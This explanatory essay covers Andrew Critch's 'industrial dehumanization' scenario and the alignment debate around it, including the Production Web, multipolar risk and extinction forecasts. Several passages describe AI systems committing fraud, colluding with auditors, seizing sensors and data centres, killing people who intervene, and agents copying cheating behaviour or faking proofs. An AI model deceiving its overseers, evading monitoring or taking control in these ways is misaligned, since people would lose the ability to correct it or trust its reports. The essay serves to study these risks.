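# Andrew Critch's "extinction by industrial dehumanization" scenario

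## What is industrial dehumanization, and how would it lead to extinction?

Industrial dehumanization is the gradual removal of humans from the economy, first as producers and then as consumers. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, named it in October 2024 in an essay on why he had gone to work on AI for healthcare. He thinks it could end in human extinction without any single rogue AI causing it. He expects the process to be *multipolar*, meaning that many powerful AI systems, companies or states take part and none dominates. It would take years or decades, and some people, perhaps only a small fraction of humanity, would go along with it.

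Critch divides industry in two. The *machine economy* consists of the industries needed to build and maintain machines: mining, materials, real estate, construction, utilities, manufacturing and freight. The *human economy* consists of the industries that serve humans but not machines, such as healthcare, agriculture, education and entertainment. In his scenario, the machine economy grows until it can sustain itself while the human economy shrinks, and people die from pollution, resource depletion, armed conflict or some combination of these. Agriculture's place in the human economy is important in the most recent version of the scenario.

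Most research on catastrophic risk from AI has been about *alignment*, the problem of getting an AI system to act in accordance with the values of somebody else, such as a user, a company or humanity as a whole. Much of that research stems from a fear of *loss of control*, an event in which particular AI systems escape human direction. Critch shares this fear but treats loss of control as a separate risk from industrial dehumanization. He told a commenter that if AI systems break loose and then build an economy that kills everyone, he counts those deaths under loss of control. Industrial dehumanization covers only futures in which humanity dies out without such an event. The main dispute about the idea is whether that could happen if every AI system really served its owner.

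The argument predates the name "industrial dehumanization." In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) listed the "economic displacement of humans" among the social conditions that make an AI catastrophe more likely. Critch developed that condition into a story about a "production web" of automated companies in his post *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, published on 31 March 2021. He and his Berkeley colleague Stuart Russell retold the story in *TASRA* (2023), as part of a taxonomy of large-scale risks from AI. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025), which followed the 2024 essay, gives another version for people who hear that AI might kill everyone and ask how.

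Critch himself points to similar earlier ideas in Philip K. Dick's short story "Autofac" and in the work of Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist and blogger who coined the phrase "ascended economy". In *Ascended Economy?* (2016), on his blog Slate Star Codex, Alexander starts with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor believes in progress, its workers have families to feed, its chief executive wants a yacht, and a mother buys one of the cars to drive her child to soccer. He then imagines software and robots replacing the inventor, the workers and the chief executive, one profitable decision at a time. An algorithm owns the shares, and the batteries go into trucks that haul raw materials. The company still grows, but it no longer involves or benefits any people.

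Alexander was not sure this could happen. He could imagine a small closed loop in which one firm turns steel into mining robots, another uses the robots to produce steel, and the two trade forever. But the first companies in history had to sell to humans, and the next ones had to sell to companies that sold to humans, so every chain of sales should end with a human customer. Nobody has a reason to pay for a loop that serves no human. He concluded that such loops would form only by accident, and he expected superintelligence to emerge from a laboratory long before this kind of economy could develop. Critch added a mechanism by which the loop closes even though nobody wants it to.

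### The Production Web

The scenario begins when researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning, and rival tech companies use it to build popular "management assistants". The software reads a firm's cash flows, workflows and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can also manage their staff directly, including work that takes soft skills, such as settling conflicts. So far, the scenario requires only AI that can do a manager's job.

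Firms that keep humans in charge of decisions then fall behind competitors that don't. In the 2023 version, some companies insist on principle on keeping human workers, and they fail because they can't match the prices of their automated rivals. The scenario requires automation to be cheaper and faster at nearly every job, and it requires holdouts to lose out quickly in the market, which some readers think assumes too much market efficiency. Meanwhile, life gets better for most people. Goods are cheap, and severance packages are sometimes generous enough to retire on, so hardly anyone at this stage has a motive to stop the shift to automation.

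Next, the automated firms start to prefer doing business with one another. They close deals faster, handle more of them at once and negotiate more inventively, while a partner that has to wait for human approval slows them down. Each firm picks the quickest suppliers and customers it can find, and these are increasingly other automated firms. This answers Alexander's puzzle, because a closed loop can form without any investor financing it for its own sake.

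The web becomes self-sufficient once its companies can supply all of its inputs. Critch names companies in materials, real estate, construction and utilities, and the 2023 version adds freight and logistics. He also includes a new generation of "precision manufacturing" companies, whose robots can build almost anything given raw materials, a site, a few 3D printers and electricity. One company in the web develops an engineering assistant that can upgrade the management assistant, so even the software no longer depends on people.

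This is the most demanding step in the scenario. If even one essential part or repair could come only from humans, they could still bargain by withholding it. Critch and Krueger write that an economy in which machines do most of the trading and consuming is bleak, but doesn't threaten human survival until some combination of companies can sustain and expand an economy without any humans, because people then have nothing to bargain with. They call such an economy *prepotent*, meaning that it changes the Earth at least as much as humanity has and that no group of humans can stop it, even by unanimous agreement.

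In the 2021 version, nobody notices the problem in time. Banks are too slow for the web, so its companies switch to purely digital currencies, which removes the paper trail an auditor would follow. The companies' true objectives lie in huge, opaque networks of parameters left over from the early boom in management software, and even their boards of directors can't tell whether the firms are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. The courts do little to help because antitrust policy is guided by consumer welfare, and consumers are enjoying abundant cheap goods. This step in the scenario therefore depends both on opaque companies and on a legal system that focuses mainly on kinds of harm that haven't occurred yet.

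By the time people are certain that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival, they depend on those companies for their basic needs, and the facilities are everywhere and well defended. Critch and Russell compare this to some ants that feed on acacia trees, lose the ability to digest anything else, and end up guarding the trees. They also compare it to the fossil fuel industry, which humans built but find very hard to shut down or even regulate. The oil example shows that an industry can resist control without having a mind of its own. But oil companies resist through human executives, lobbyists and customers, and a fully automated web of companies would have to manage without them or find substitutes.

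The last step is depletion. The companies no longer need to keep humans happy, so less and less of what they do benefits anyone, and things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen in the air, dwindle until humans can't survive. Critch and Krueger support this step with what they call the Human Fragility Argument. People need a narrow range of temperatures, breathable air, liquid water, low radiation and complicated food, while machines already work under the ocean, in space and on Mars. Any particular route to an unlivable Earth is unlikely, but there are many, and losing just one of the conditions people need is enough to kill them. A vast and unstoppable change to the planet will therefore probably be fatal unless someone takes care to keep the Earth livable.

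Critch and Krueger leave open how much care would be enough. They compare an arbitrary prepotent AI system to an arbitrary planet, which would almost certainly be deadly to humans. But an economy that began by selling things to humans is not arbitrary in this sense, and they accept that the odds depend on how much effort people put into safety beforehand. They also say the leading automated companies might coordinate to give humans something like welfare payments and environmental protection, for reasons unrelated to what humans produce.

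Of the two main versions of the story, the 2021 one ends with humanity dying out, while in the 2023 one people must decide when and how to physically shut down the web. The best case is an orderly shutdown followed by decades of economic dislocation, deprivation and possibly famine. The worst case is a war with the automated companies, or human extinction before anyone can organize a defense.

### Why the details hardly matter

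Critch meant the story as an example of a *robust agent-agnostic process* (RAAP), not as a forecast of particular events. A RAAP tends to reach the same outcome whichever agents carry out its steps. His everyday example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one friend gets distracted, the rest keep going and the straggler hurries to catch up. It is agent-agnostic because different friends take the lead at different moments without changing where the group eats. If you wanted to keep one friend away from the restaurant, it might be easier to talk the whole group out of going than to talk that friend into leaving the group.

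Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped Critch with the concept, explained it in terms of markets. Sometimes roles such as producer and consumer account for an outcome better than the choices of any particular firm do. An analyst should then ask whether there are monopolies or unions, and whether companies are likely to capture their regulators, before asking what a particular company will decide.

To show the idea at work, Critch wrote the Production Web three times and changed who does what.

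| Version | Who loses their jobs first | What happens to banks and regulators |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Managers; software that replaces engineers follows | Companies abandon banks for digital currencies, and audits reveal little |
| 1b | Engineers; software that replaces managers follows | Governments fail to regulate the companies, as in 1a |
| 1c | Managers, as in 1a | Some banks automate and keep the web's business; regulators demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules boom and stricter ones relax theirs or fall behind |

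Version 1c is the most instructive because its institutions respond as a critic of 1a would want. Banks adapt, and regulators ask how each company's spending serves its objectives and how those objectives benefit society. Some people appeal to their governments to shut the web down. These efforts don't help, because a country that insists on strict rules falls behind one that doesn't, and by the end a shutdown would mean civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them. In all three versions, automation increases, human control declines, and humans eventually go extinct.

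A fourth version happens faster. A fictional company releases free bargaining software to get people to trade in its new currency, and developers use the software to build organizations that run themselves. Within a year these organizations are giving away houses, and the public is delighted. In the second year, three of them start to cover the Earth with factories that build factories. Each factory takes about six hours to assemble and produces five more every day. Farmland, water and air are lost, as in the earlier versions.

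Critch attributes the common ending to a *control loop*, a feedback mechanism that corrects deviations, as a thermostat does with room temperature. Here the control loop is competitive pressure to produce. A company that slows down to consult its human managers loses business, and the loss either pushes it back toward automation or removes it from the market. A country with strict regulators faces the same pressure. The result is the same whether a bank automates itself or an automated rival replaces it. Critch wondered whether "resilient" might be a better word than "robust", and it does fit, because people can disturb such a process but it recovers.

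If Critch is right about the loop, we can predict that automated systems will tend to displace humans, even if we can't predict which jobs will go first. But the loop is far from established. Critch wrote every version of the scenario himself and kept the competitive pressure strong in all of them, so their shared ending illustrates the concept but isn't evidence that real economies behave this way. That evidence would have to come from studying how strong the pressure is in actual industries.

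RAAPs aren't confined to economies, and not all of them are bad. Critch imagines two countries that each promise to annihilate the other if their sensors detect an attack. When a sensor malfunctions, everyone dies, whether a computer or a misinformed officer launches the missiles, because each side relied on deterring a threat with a threat. On the hopeful side, he endorses a proposal for regulatory solutions for AI to compete in something like a market, which would help oversight keep pace with the technology.

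People who blame the agents for industrial dehumanization will try to make sure that every company and AI system has a strong preference against pushing humans aside, while people who blame the process will try to reduce competitive pressure to a tolerable level and give companies more cooperative ways to deal with one another. Critch regards the two views as compatible, just as chemistry and biology can both describe the same human body, and thinks that humanity arguably needs both remedies. He admits that no one has yet worked out what a "tolerable level" would be in any given industry.

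### Who would be responsible

When a process works the same way no matter who takes part in it, nobody is obviously accountable for it. The first question in Critch and Russell's taxonomy is whether a unified group, such as a company or an army, was primarily accountable for creating an AI that harmed society on a large scale. If not, the harm belongs to Type 1, "diffusion of responsibility". The taxonomy uses a method from safety engineering, in which engineers map the ways a system can fail by asking questions that together cover every possibility.

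If there was such a group, the type depends on what its members expected and wanted. The case is Type 2 if they expected no large impact, Type 3 if they expected a large impact without much danger, and Type 4 if they foresaw the harm and carried on without intending it. If they meant to do harm, the case is criminal weaponization (Type 5), or state weaponization (Type 6) if the group was acting for a government.

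The Production Web falls under Type 1 because no one builds it as a whole. It forms as each company builds or buys software for its own sensible reasons. A real event of this type is the "flash crash" of 2010, when stock-trading algorithms from many firms interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market in minutes. The crash shows that automated systems can interact in ways none of their owners intended. But humans stepped in and reversed the damage, and the extinction argument depends on a case in which they can't.

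For that, Critch and Russell turn to algal blooms, which live on sunlight and seawater, need nothing from people and sometimes release toxins that harm swimmers. A closed loop of automated industry might be harmful in the same incidental way. They reduce the story to four steps:

1. AI spreads during a period when it helps its users.
2. Humans hand over control bit by bit, because companies compete to work faster internally and to close deals faster by favoring other automated companies.
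3. People fail to agree on when to slow down or stop, and by how much.
4. Once the loop has closed, the companies have no incentive from production or consumption to protect human well-being, and eventually they do harm.

The scenario depends heavily on the failure to agree on a stopping point, since a society that could agree on one could stop earlier. This is also why Critch and Russell's remedies rely on regulation and global oversight. The final step is less secure than it looks in a list, because having no incentive to protect people is not the same as having an incentive to hurt them. For the lack of protection to lead to extinction, humans must again be fragile, and the side effects must be large enough to ruin the conditions that people live in.

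Critch and Tsimerman fill that gap with a concrete account of how humanity could die out. They sort scenarios by intent instead of accountability, asking whether anyone meant to kill humanity and, if so, whether it was a state, an institution, an individual or an AI system. Their story of *unintentional* omnicide, in which nobody sets out to kill humanity, starts with language models handling business correspondence in 2026. Humanoid robots become common assistants from 2027. They listen patiently and keep secrets, people befriend them, and they gain legal rights in more and more places. AI politicians follow, at first as advisers to human candidates who all but promise to follow their advice without question. In 2030 unionized robots enter the workforce as legal persons, and they soon account for most of the world's production and consumption.

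Unlike the Production Web, this version explains why voters don't stop the process. Humans are now a minority of voters as well as of customers. In one region after another, land earns more when used for solar panels and other machine infrastructure than for crops. Food grows scarce, and fewer and fewer people can afford it. In some places, pollution that is toxic to humans but harmless to machines increases. People protest, and the machines kill those who turn violent "as pests", which is hard to reconcile with the idea that no one intends the deaths. Most of the rest starve or die from other side effects of the machine economy within a few years of the world abandoning farming.

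## Would it still happen if every AI served its owner?

Several alignment researchers replied to Critch's 2021 post that the machines in his story don't serve their owners. In their view, the Production Web would never form if people solved *single-agent alignment*, the problem of getting an AI system to try to do what its own user or owner wants. (The 2021 comments also call this "single-single", "one-to-one" or "intent" alignment.)

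The answer affects what researchers should work on. Critch expected trillion-dollar tech companies to work hard on single-agent alignment for commercial reasons, so he wanted new researchers who cared about extinction to study how AI-run companies and countries could bargain with each other. That advice looks much weaker if only misaligned AI could cause the disaster.

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, wrote that the management assistants aren't aligned with the people who use them, so the failure is a familiar one. She accepted that having many AI systems could cause extra problems. Systems serving different users might fall into a tragedy of the commons, where each does the best it can for its own user and all the users end up worse off. Aligned AI might also have to compete with unaligned AI already in use. But she didn't think Critch's story was about either problem.

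### Why an aligned firm wouldn't lose

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, supported the objection by arguing that competition can't eliminate firms whose AI truly serves their shareholders. Such an AI will still automate everything, join the production web and produce as efficiently as it can, because a richer firm can do more for its shareholders later. Until the firm pays out the money, it behaves just like one run only for production, so it has no competitive disadvantage. Competition determines how much firms produce and invest, but someone still decides what to do with the proceeds.

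Christiano also objected to the scenario's ending, in which people run out of food and oxygen while the machines still get their factories and electricity. He argued that machines working for people would put the same effort into securing food and air. He asked Critch to describe the decisions that an aligned AI chief executive makes as its company stops benefiting humanity.

The original story's wording supports Christiano's reading. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* describes the companies as having opaque objectives that differ from what anyone intended. Christiano took this as a direct statement that the companies are misaligned. Critch replied that he would have said "imperfectly aligned" but was happy to go along with "misaligned".

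Christiano's argument only protects shareholders, and many people own no shares. Machines that faithfully served a small class of owners could let everyone else starve. That would be horrific, but it wouldn't be extinction unless the owners died too. One commenter suggested that owners could also be harmed, because a company trying to raise the value of its shares can succeed while poisoning the society its shareholders live in. An AI that did this would be misaligned by Christiano's standard, since the owners don't want to be poisoned, even though it might be following its board's instructions exactly.

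### The board that stopped checking

Critch answered with a story about an automated chief executive. At first it holds regular "alignment check-ins", where the board gives it feedback. The board comes to see these as slow and bureaucratic, and tells the system to act without them so the company can keep up with its rivals. The system may warn that its decisions will be less aligned with what the board wants, but the board tells it to go ahead. Every company's board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they fail to strike a deal, and Critch points to antitrust law as one obstacle. He considers the AI highly aligned with its board, because the board told it to speed up.

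Christiano thought an AI that keeps him "locally happy" while drifting further from what he really wants was a central example of misalignment. He would expect this if nobody made any progress on alignment and companies put existing machine learning systems in charge. He compared it to someone who takes your things and won't give them back unless you check every day. He also saw a clear case of misalignment in an AI that behaves well only when people can check and understands that its actions will lead to their deaths.

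If the automated chief executive foresees the deaths and keeps quiet, it isn't serving its owners in any ordinary sense, and if it warns the directors, they are knowingly risking their own lives if they go ahead. Critch's scenario is most plausible if neither the AI nor the board can tell that many small concessions will add up to a disaster, which is a lot to assume about a system that runs a company better than any human could.

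Another commenter guessed that the two men disagreed about how hard the check-ins would be. If a small team can do one in a couple of days, the system starts out only slightly misaligned, and the board is giving up an easy safeguard under pressure from competitors. But if a check-in takes a large share of the effort that went into training the system, the system was never very aligned.

Christiano also doubted that commercial incentives would be enough to make companies solve single-agent alignment. Customers might be content with a system that appears to do a good job, pleases the board and passes every audit that humans can follow. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) supports this view. It describes AI systems that try to appear successful on tasks that are hard to check, and blames this mostly on how developers grade such tasks in training. This weakens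 Critch's case for sending new researchers elsewhere, but makes his drifting chief executive more believable.

### Alignment as a matter of degree

Critch meant alignment as a matter of degree, but thought Christiano was treating it as something a system either has or lacks. He warned against rounding a number close to 1 up to 1, because 1 to the millionth power is still 1, but 0.9999 to the millionth power is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

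The tiny number is a good guide to the danger only if a single bad decision is fatal, or if every decision makes the company slightly less aligned and nothing corrects this. If 0.9999 is the chance that any one decision is acceptable, and errors are independent, the tiny number is the chance that a million decisions in a row are all acceptable. We should expect about 100 bad ones in the million, but companies often survive bad decisions. Whether anyone can repair the damage matters much more than whether every decision is acceptable.

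The check-ins matter so much in Critch's story because they would pull the company back. He considered whether a sufficiently well-aligned system might correct itself and become more aligned over time, but he doubted that many systems would start out close enough to perfect for this to happen.

A commenter offered a small model of how nearly aligned systems could still do great harm. Two AI systems each give 90% weight to human values and 10% to controlling resources. Their training leads them to a *Nash equilibrium*, where neither can do better by changing only its own behavior. If the only equilibrium is a ruthless race for resources, they might make the Earth uninhabitable. The commenter also criticized the model, arguing that an AI that chose its plans by predicting what humans would approve of would reject the race, and that systems this bad at bargaining would probably be bad at acquiring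 resources too.

Christiano was fine with treating alignment as a matter of degree. He objected that the machines in the story know they could do much better for their owners and don't care, so they would score badly on any scale of alignment.

### How quickly would ruthless investors win?

Critch expects alignment to slip because those whose only plan for their resources is to acquire more tend to outcompete anyone who wants something else, such as good relationships between people and their children. Christiano agreed that this would happen but thought it would be extremely slow. He wrote that if the average saver saves 99% of their income and you save only 95%, your share of the world will fall by "about half" by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold.

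The loss is actually smaller than that if wealth grows in proportion to the saving rate. While the economy grows 10,000-fold, your wealth grows by a factor of 10,000^(0.95/0.99), or about 6,900. The fraction of your original share that you keep is

10,000^(0.95/0.99 − 1) ≈ 0.69.

You keep about 69%, and the economy would have to grow roughly 28 million-fold before you lost half. The corrected figure strengthens Christiano's point.

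The result is much worse for people who save at ordinary rates. Christiano put the global saving rate at about 25%. If you saved 25% while everyone else saved 99%, the same growth would make you about ten times richer, but you would keep only a thousandth of your original share. You could probably buy all the manufactured goods you wanted, but farmland is limited, and its price depends on what richer bidders will pay. In Critch and Tsimerman's version of the scenario, solar panels displace crops in this way.

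Christiano thought that people could secure a rapidly rising quality of life with only a small fraction of what they started with, and noted that taxes usually move far more than this from high savers to low savers. If competition caused a catastrophe, he expected it to happen through war or insecure property rights, and he wanted to discuss treaties that could prevent it. Critch agreed that supporting humans would take very few resources in the long run. He thought the advantage from ignoring human values would be larger early on, while many powers were still developing advanced AI.

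The calculation also assumes that everyone earns the same return on their savings. If your wealth grew at only nine-tenths of the general rate, you would keep about 40% of your share instead of 69%. So Critch could still be right if ruthless companies earn higher returns, and Christiano asked him why they would.

### A subculture that others copy

Critch answered with a scenario in which two cultures both have powerful AI and want to preserve human values. In one, a subculture starts to value efficiency above everything else. Its fully automated companies make the host culture so productive that the host culture begins to threaten its rival. By then the host culture's leaders have little power to control the subculture. The rival culture lets a similar subculture grow in order to keep up, and no single step is large enough to alarm regulators.

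In this version, extinction can happen even if AI serves its owners well, because the owners don't care whether humanity survives. Critch later named a similar attitude *successionism*, meaning acceptance that machines will replace humanity within our lifetimes.

Christiano asked why the ruthless subculture would outcompete people who care about human flourishing but still invest to gain influence. Critch replied that the easiest way for those people to gain influence is often to invest in the ruthless companies or copy them, which leads to more such companies. These companies can coordinate easily because they share the same simple goal. Critch based this point on a suggestion by Wei Dai, another writer on AI risk, that groups with unified values may outcompete groups with mixed ones.

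Christiano objected that copying explains how an advantage spreads, but not how the ruthless companies got it. He also couldn't see why firms competing for profit would help one another. An American widget maker that gave its best ideas to Chinese widget makers would lose out to one that sold them, and selling them would also benefit the United States. He therefore saw no reason for the two countries' widget industries to cooperate any better than the countries themselves. Critch suggested that two automated monopolies could agree to charge each other less if both gained from it.

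The monopolies are a weak example because companies that cared about people could make the same deal. Critch offers a better candidate when he says that machines will succeed at bargaining over simple objectives, such as production, and fail over complex ones, such as safeguarding human values. Two companies can sign a contract for a certain amount of steel and check that it arrives, but two countries would find it much harder to write a contract about how much control humans should keep. That difference could give production an advantage, though no one in the 2021 debate estimated how large it would be.

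Both sides of the debate could cite two cases from 2026 in which AI agents copied bad behavior from one another. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses a swarm of agents that picked up bad behavior through a message board, which they probably wouldn't have found unless they had already been looking for ways to cheat. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes fake mathematical proofs that spread through a library the agents shared. According to the website tbreak, about 24% of those agents resisted, for example by warning their peers or filing complaints, but they had no tools to enforce the rules. This is close to what Critch had in mind, because the well-behaved agents couldn't stop the others without an institution to back them up. Christiano could reply that an agent that cheats because others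 did isn't doing what its user wants, so developers should fix the agent.

### Would honest advisers be enough?

Carl Shulman, who studies how advanced AI could change society, argued that governments would step in. If single-agent alignment works well enough that AIs won't lie to their owners about humanity's coming extermination, superintelligent advisers will tell the leaders of the major powers that they and everyone else are about to die. These governments already regulate companies and invade small countries for much less serious reasons, and they have avoided destroying one another with nuclear weapons.

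Shulman thought a deal was feasible because few parties would have to agree. In 2021 he put the economies of the United States, its NATO allies and Japan at more than $40 trillion, and China's at more than $14 trillion, out of a world total above $130 trillion. Powers this large could accept a costly slowdown and still stay ahead of smaller rivals. He added that this could change if AI let tiny firms and countries match the superpowers before the superpowers could block them.

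Critch put at least a 10% chance on a race to the bottom between cultures ending in extinction this century, and he asked whether Shulman was ruling out such a race. Shulman wasn't, and wrote that the United States and China "might well wreck the world" by knowingly taking enormous risks, though he thought they probably wouldn't. But he found it hard to imagine competition among corporate boards killing everyone without an extreme failure of single-agent alignment in both companies and governments.

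Another commenter described a war caused by honest but mistaken AI advice. Leaders hand military decisions to systems that are mostly aligned but bad at bargaining. The systems recommend hair-trigger threats, which lead to a war that moves too fast for anyone to stop. Shulman doubted that leaders would irreversibly hand over so much to such incompetent systems, and he expected any AI powerful enough to be trusted with nuclear weapons to be decent at forecasting this risk. The commenter was less sure, since leaders might see a system do well in many other fields and wrongly assume it was good at this one too.

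I think Shulman's argument is strongest for a danger that advisers can describe clearly and leaders can agree to stop. The Production Web is a harder case for it, because each step brings profits and cheap goods while the deaths come much later. An honest adviser might estimate a 20% chance that this process ends in extinction, and governments could argue over that estimate for years. Shulman later told 80,000 Hours, a careers organization, that he didn't support AI companies voluntarily pausing their research but saw a stronger case for binding international controls closer to "crunch time".

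### A story that needs both failures

Critch's post prompted Christiano to publish a scenario he had written a few months earlier, *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (April 2021). Its economy closely resembles the Production Web. Automated factories mostly make parts for other automated factories, and human chief executives need AI assistants to tell them what to say about their companies. People can no longer judge how the machines work, so they judge them by results.

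The first failures are small. A financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme, and a factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist. People respond by installing more sensors and penalizing any AI whose fraud they later discover. The AIs learn to keep anything from looking wrong, even in hindsight. Eventually they take over the sensors and the data centers, send themselves perfect reports forever, and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene.

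Christiano said that every machine in his story is misaligned. None of them was trying to help people and failing because of how it interacted with the others. He thought single-agent alignment would be enough to prevent the Production Web too, although he saw many other existential risks from AI that it wouldn't prevent. Coordination still matters in his story. People could shut the machines down partway through, but a country that did so alone would have to accept becoming militarily irrelevant.

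Rohin Shah, who created the Alignment Newsletter, compared the two stories that April and concluded that each relies on both a failure of alignment and a failure of coordination. If people fixed either failure, or even made it much less bad, he would no longer find the stories very plausible. He guessed that alignment was the better target for additional technical research, but thought a researcher's own interests should usually matter more when choosing between the two.

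Critch agreed that both failures matter. He said he had never wanted people like Christiano to stop working on alignment, but was objecting to a field where almost everyone worried about extinction studied alignment and almost nobody studied cooperation. Still, this is a large concession, because good single-agent alignment would then make the original Production Web hard to believe. It is less of a problem for the version with the ruthless subculture, where the machines do what their owners want and the owners no longer care whether humanity survives.

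## Why does Critch expect people to allow it, and what would he do about it?

Owners who don't care whether humanity survives were a side issue in the 2021 debate, but by October 2024 Critch saw them as the main cause of industrial dehumanization. Someone counts as a successionist only if they accept that machines will lead to human extinction within our lifetimes; believing that AI will become a new species isn't enough.

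Critch describes six attitudes that can lead people to allow human extinction. Some people, whom he compares to tobacco companies, expect to die anyway and care more about their own goals, or their tribe's, than about everyone else. Others are fixated on a short-term goal, like oil executives who do nothing about global warming. Misanthropes think humanity deserves to be punished for the harm it has done. Some transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human limits, would sacrifice humanity to achieve that. People in love with an AI may find it beautiful to give up their own lives, or everyone's, for its sake. People who see AI systems as humanity's children may think of extinction as one generation making way for the next.

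The first two attitudes don't fit the definition well. A short-sighted executive hasn't accepted human extinction, because he isn't thinking about it. Shulman's honest advisers might change his mind by telling him that he and his family will die, but they would have nothing new to tell someone who already expects this and doesn't mind. Critch groups the attitudes together because the people who hold them can work together. Successionist developers don't have to reveal which kind they are, and each kind can help conceal the others.

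If an obedient AI warns its successionist owner that a project will ruin the region's farmland, the owner can tell it to carry on. So the argument depends on how many people would do this and how much power they would have.

### How many successionists are there?

Critch expects 1% to 10% of humanity to knowingly tolerate industrial dehumanization as it happens, and to gain power from it until they die too. Separately, he thinks that more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, already feel okay with causing human extinction to serve other goals.

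The estimate for developers comes from Critch's conversations with hundreds of colleagues, many of whom told him that humanity probably doesn't deserve to survive. These colleagues aren't a random sample, and someone who says this in conversation may never act on it. An anonymous survey of developers would be much better evidence. The estimate for humanity as a whole is even harder to check, because it predicts how people will behave in a world that doesn't exist yet.

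A survey would need careful wording, because people disagree about what "human" means. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has defined humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life", which could include machines. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who argue for giving great weight to the distant future, count as human any descendants with at least our moral status, even if they aren't biological. So someone could sincerely oppose "human extinction" and still be content for machines to replace every living person.

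Philosophers also disagree about why extinction would be bad. Some think it would be bad only because of the suffering and early deaths along the way, so they would see nothing wrong if everyone freely decided not to have children. Others also count the loss of everything future people would have enjoyed or achieved. Derek Parfit thought the difference between losing 99% of humanity and losing all of it was much greater than the difference between peace and losing 99%. David Benatar, who thinks coming into existence is always a harm, believes a world without people would be better, but he rejects killing people to bring it about.

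None of these views would excuse the deaths in Critch's scenario, since most of the victims never agreed to anything. But successionists might use the second view to argue that if the value of the future matters most, and machines could live good lives, then the machines' future makes up for the loss of ours.

Even if Critch's numbers are right, it isn't obvious that such a small minority would win. If successionists owned 5% of the world's wealth in 2030, their wealth would have to grow by about 34% a year relative to everyone else's for them to own half by 2040. If they started with 1%, it would have to grow by about 58% a year. These rates are extraordinary, though successionists who run AI companies could also control money from investors who only want a good return.

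One commenter on Critch's argument thought that lack of support for preventing extinction wouldn't be the main obstacle, because people who strongly oppose extinction hold most of the world's economic and political power. They would instead have trouble agreeing that extinction is coming and which policies would prevent it. AI that helps people reason and forecast could help with both, and a gradual process would leave years to use it. If the commenter is right, confusion matters more than successionism. The Production Web story from 2021 fits this view, since hardly anyone in it wants humanity to die out.

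### The 85% forecast

In October 2024, Critch estimated that humanity had about a 15% chance of surviving the development of AI. He divided the other 85% between two causes, both of which depend on *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), roughly AI that can do any work a person can. He gave AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2025 and an 80% chance of arriving before the end of 2029.

| Cause | Chance of extinction | When most of the risk falls | Last deaths in that case |
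|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control of one of the first few AGI systems | 35% | 28 of the 35 points before 2030 | Before 2040 |
| Industrial dehumanization | 50% | 40 of the 50 points between 2030 and 2040 | Between 2040 and 2050 |

The third column gives the time when extinction becomes inevitable, which could be years before people die. Critch has also summarized the forecast as an 85% chance that everyone is dead by 2050. The dates in the table cover only 68 of those 85 percentage points, so most of the remaining 17 would also have to fall before 2050.

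Critch's 50% estimate for extinction by industrial dehumanization falls entirely within the 65% of futures that avoid a fatal loss of control. His numbers therefore imply that if humanity avoids that danger, industrial dehumanization still has about a 77% chance (50/65) of killing everyone. This is a very pessimistic view of a world in which AI mostly does what its owners tell it.

Critch's forecast is also much more pessimistic than those of other people who worry about these risks. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and related fields gave a median estimate of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. That question covers a longer period and includes disempowerment, so their estimates for extinction alone by 2050 should be lower still. Critch credits his confidence about when AGI will arrive to years of AI research and more than a decade of private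 forecasting practice, but outsiders can't check his private record.

One commenter doubted that industrial dehumanization would have time to kill anyone, because technology advanced enough to replace the whole human economy would also make it easy to kill everyone quickly, on purpose or by accident, even if people had nominally solved the control problem. Critch replied that his 35% already includes any extinction following a loss of control, and he agreed that if everyone is dead by 2035, loss of control is the more likely cause. His 50% mainly covers slower deaths in the 2040s.

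This answers the worry about double counting, but not the worry about speed. A terrorist could use an obedient AI to design a pandemic, which would be neither a loss of control nor a gradual change in the economy. Critch and Russell have separate categories for criminal and state weaponization, but Critch's 35%, 50% and 15% chance of survival add up to 100%, which leaves no probability for either. He does include armed conflict among the ways industrial dehumanization could kill people. But if a sudden attack counts too, the 50% doesn't only estimate the gradual process he describes.

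His estimates in 2021 were much lower. He gave a race to the bottom between cultures at least a 10% chance and a "unipolar" takeover of the world at most about a 3% chance. He said both had fallen significantly over the previous three years because computer scientists were discussing the dangers more openly and governments were pressing to regulate the tech industry.

The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable. "At least 10%" is a lower bound, so it is consistent with 50%. The race was supposed to end in *involuntary* extinction, while a small minority consents to the 2024 process. A unipolar takeover is also a narrower event than losing control of one of the first few AGI systems, since several systems might escape control without any of them ruling the world. But these differences in definition probably can't explain all of the jump from 3% to 35%, especially as the later forecast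 covers a much shorter period, so Critch seems to have become more worried about loss of control.

Critch and Tsimerman's 2025 story roughly follows the 2024 timetable, with robots joining the workforce in 2030. But the story illustrates how people might die, so the matching date is weak evidence that Critch still holds the same probabilities.

### Businesses that need living customers

Critch wants humanity to coordinate globally and give permanent protection to the industries that serve people. He would like humans to achieve *regulatory capture*, which normally means an industry gaining control over the officials who regulate it. Here humanity would be the special interest group, competing against machines. Companies that make money from living people have a commercial reason to lobby for laws that keep people alive. If these companies also get a good share of the gains from AI over the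 next few years, he hopes they can help humans keep pace with machines.

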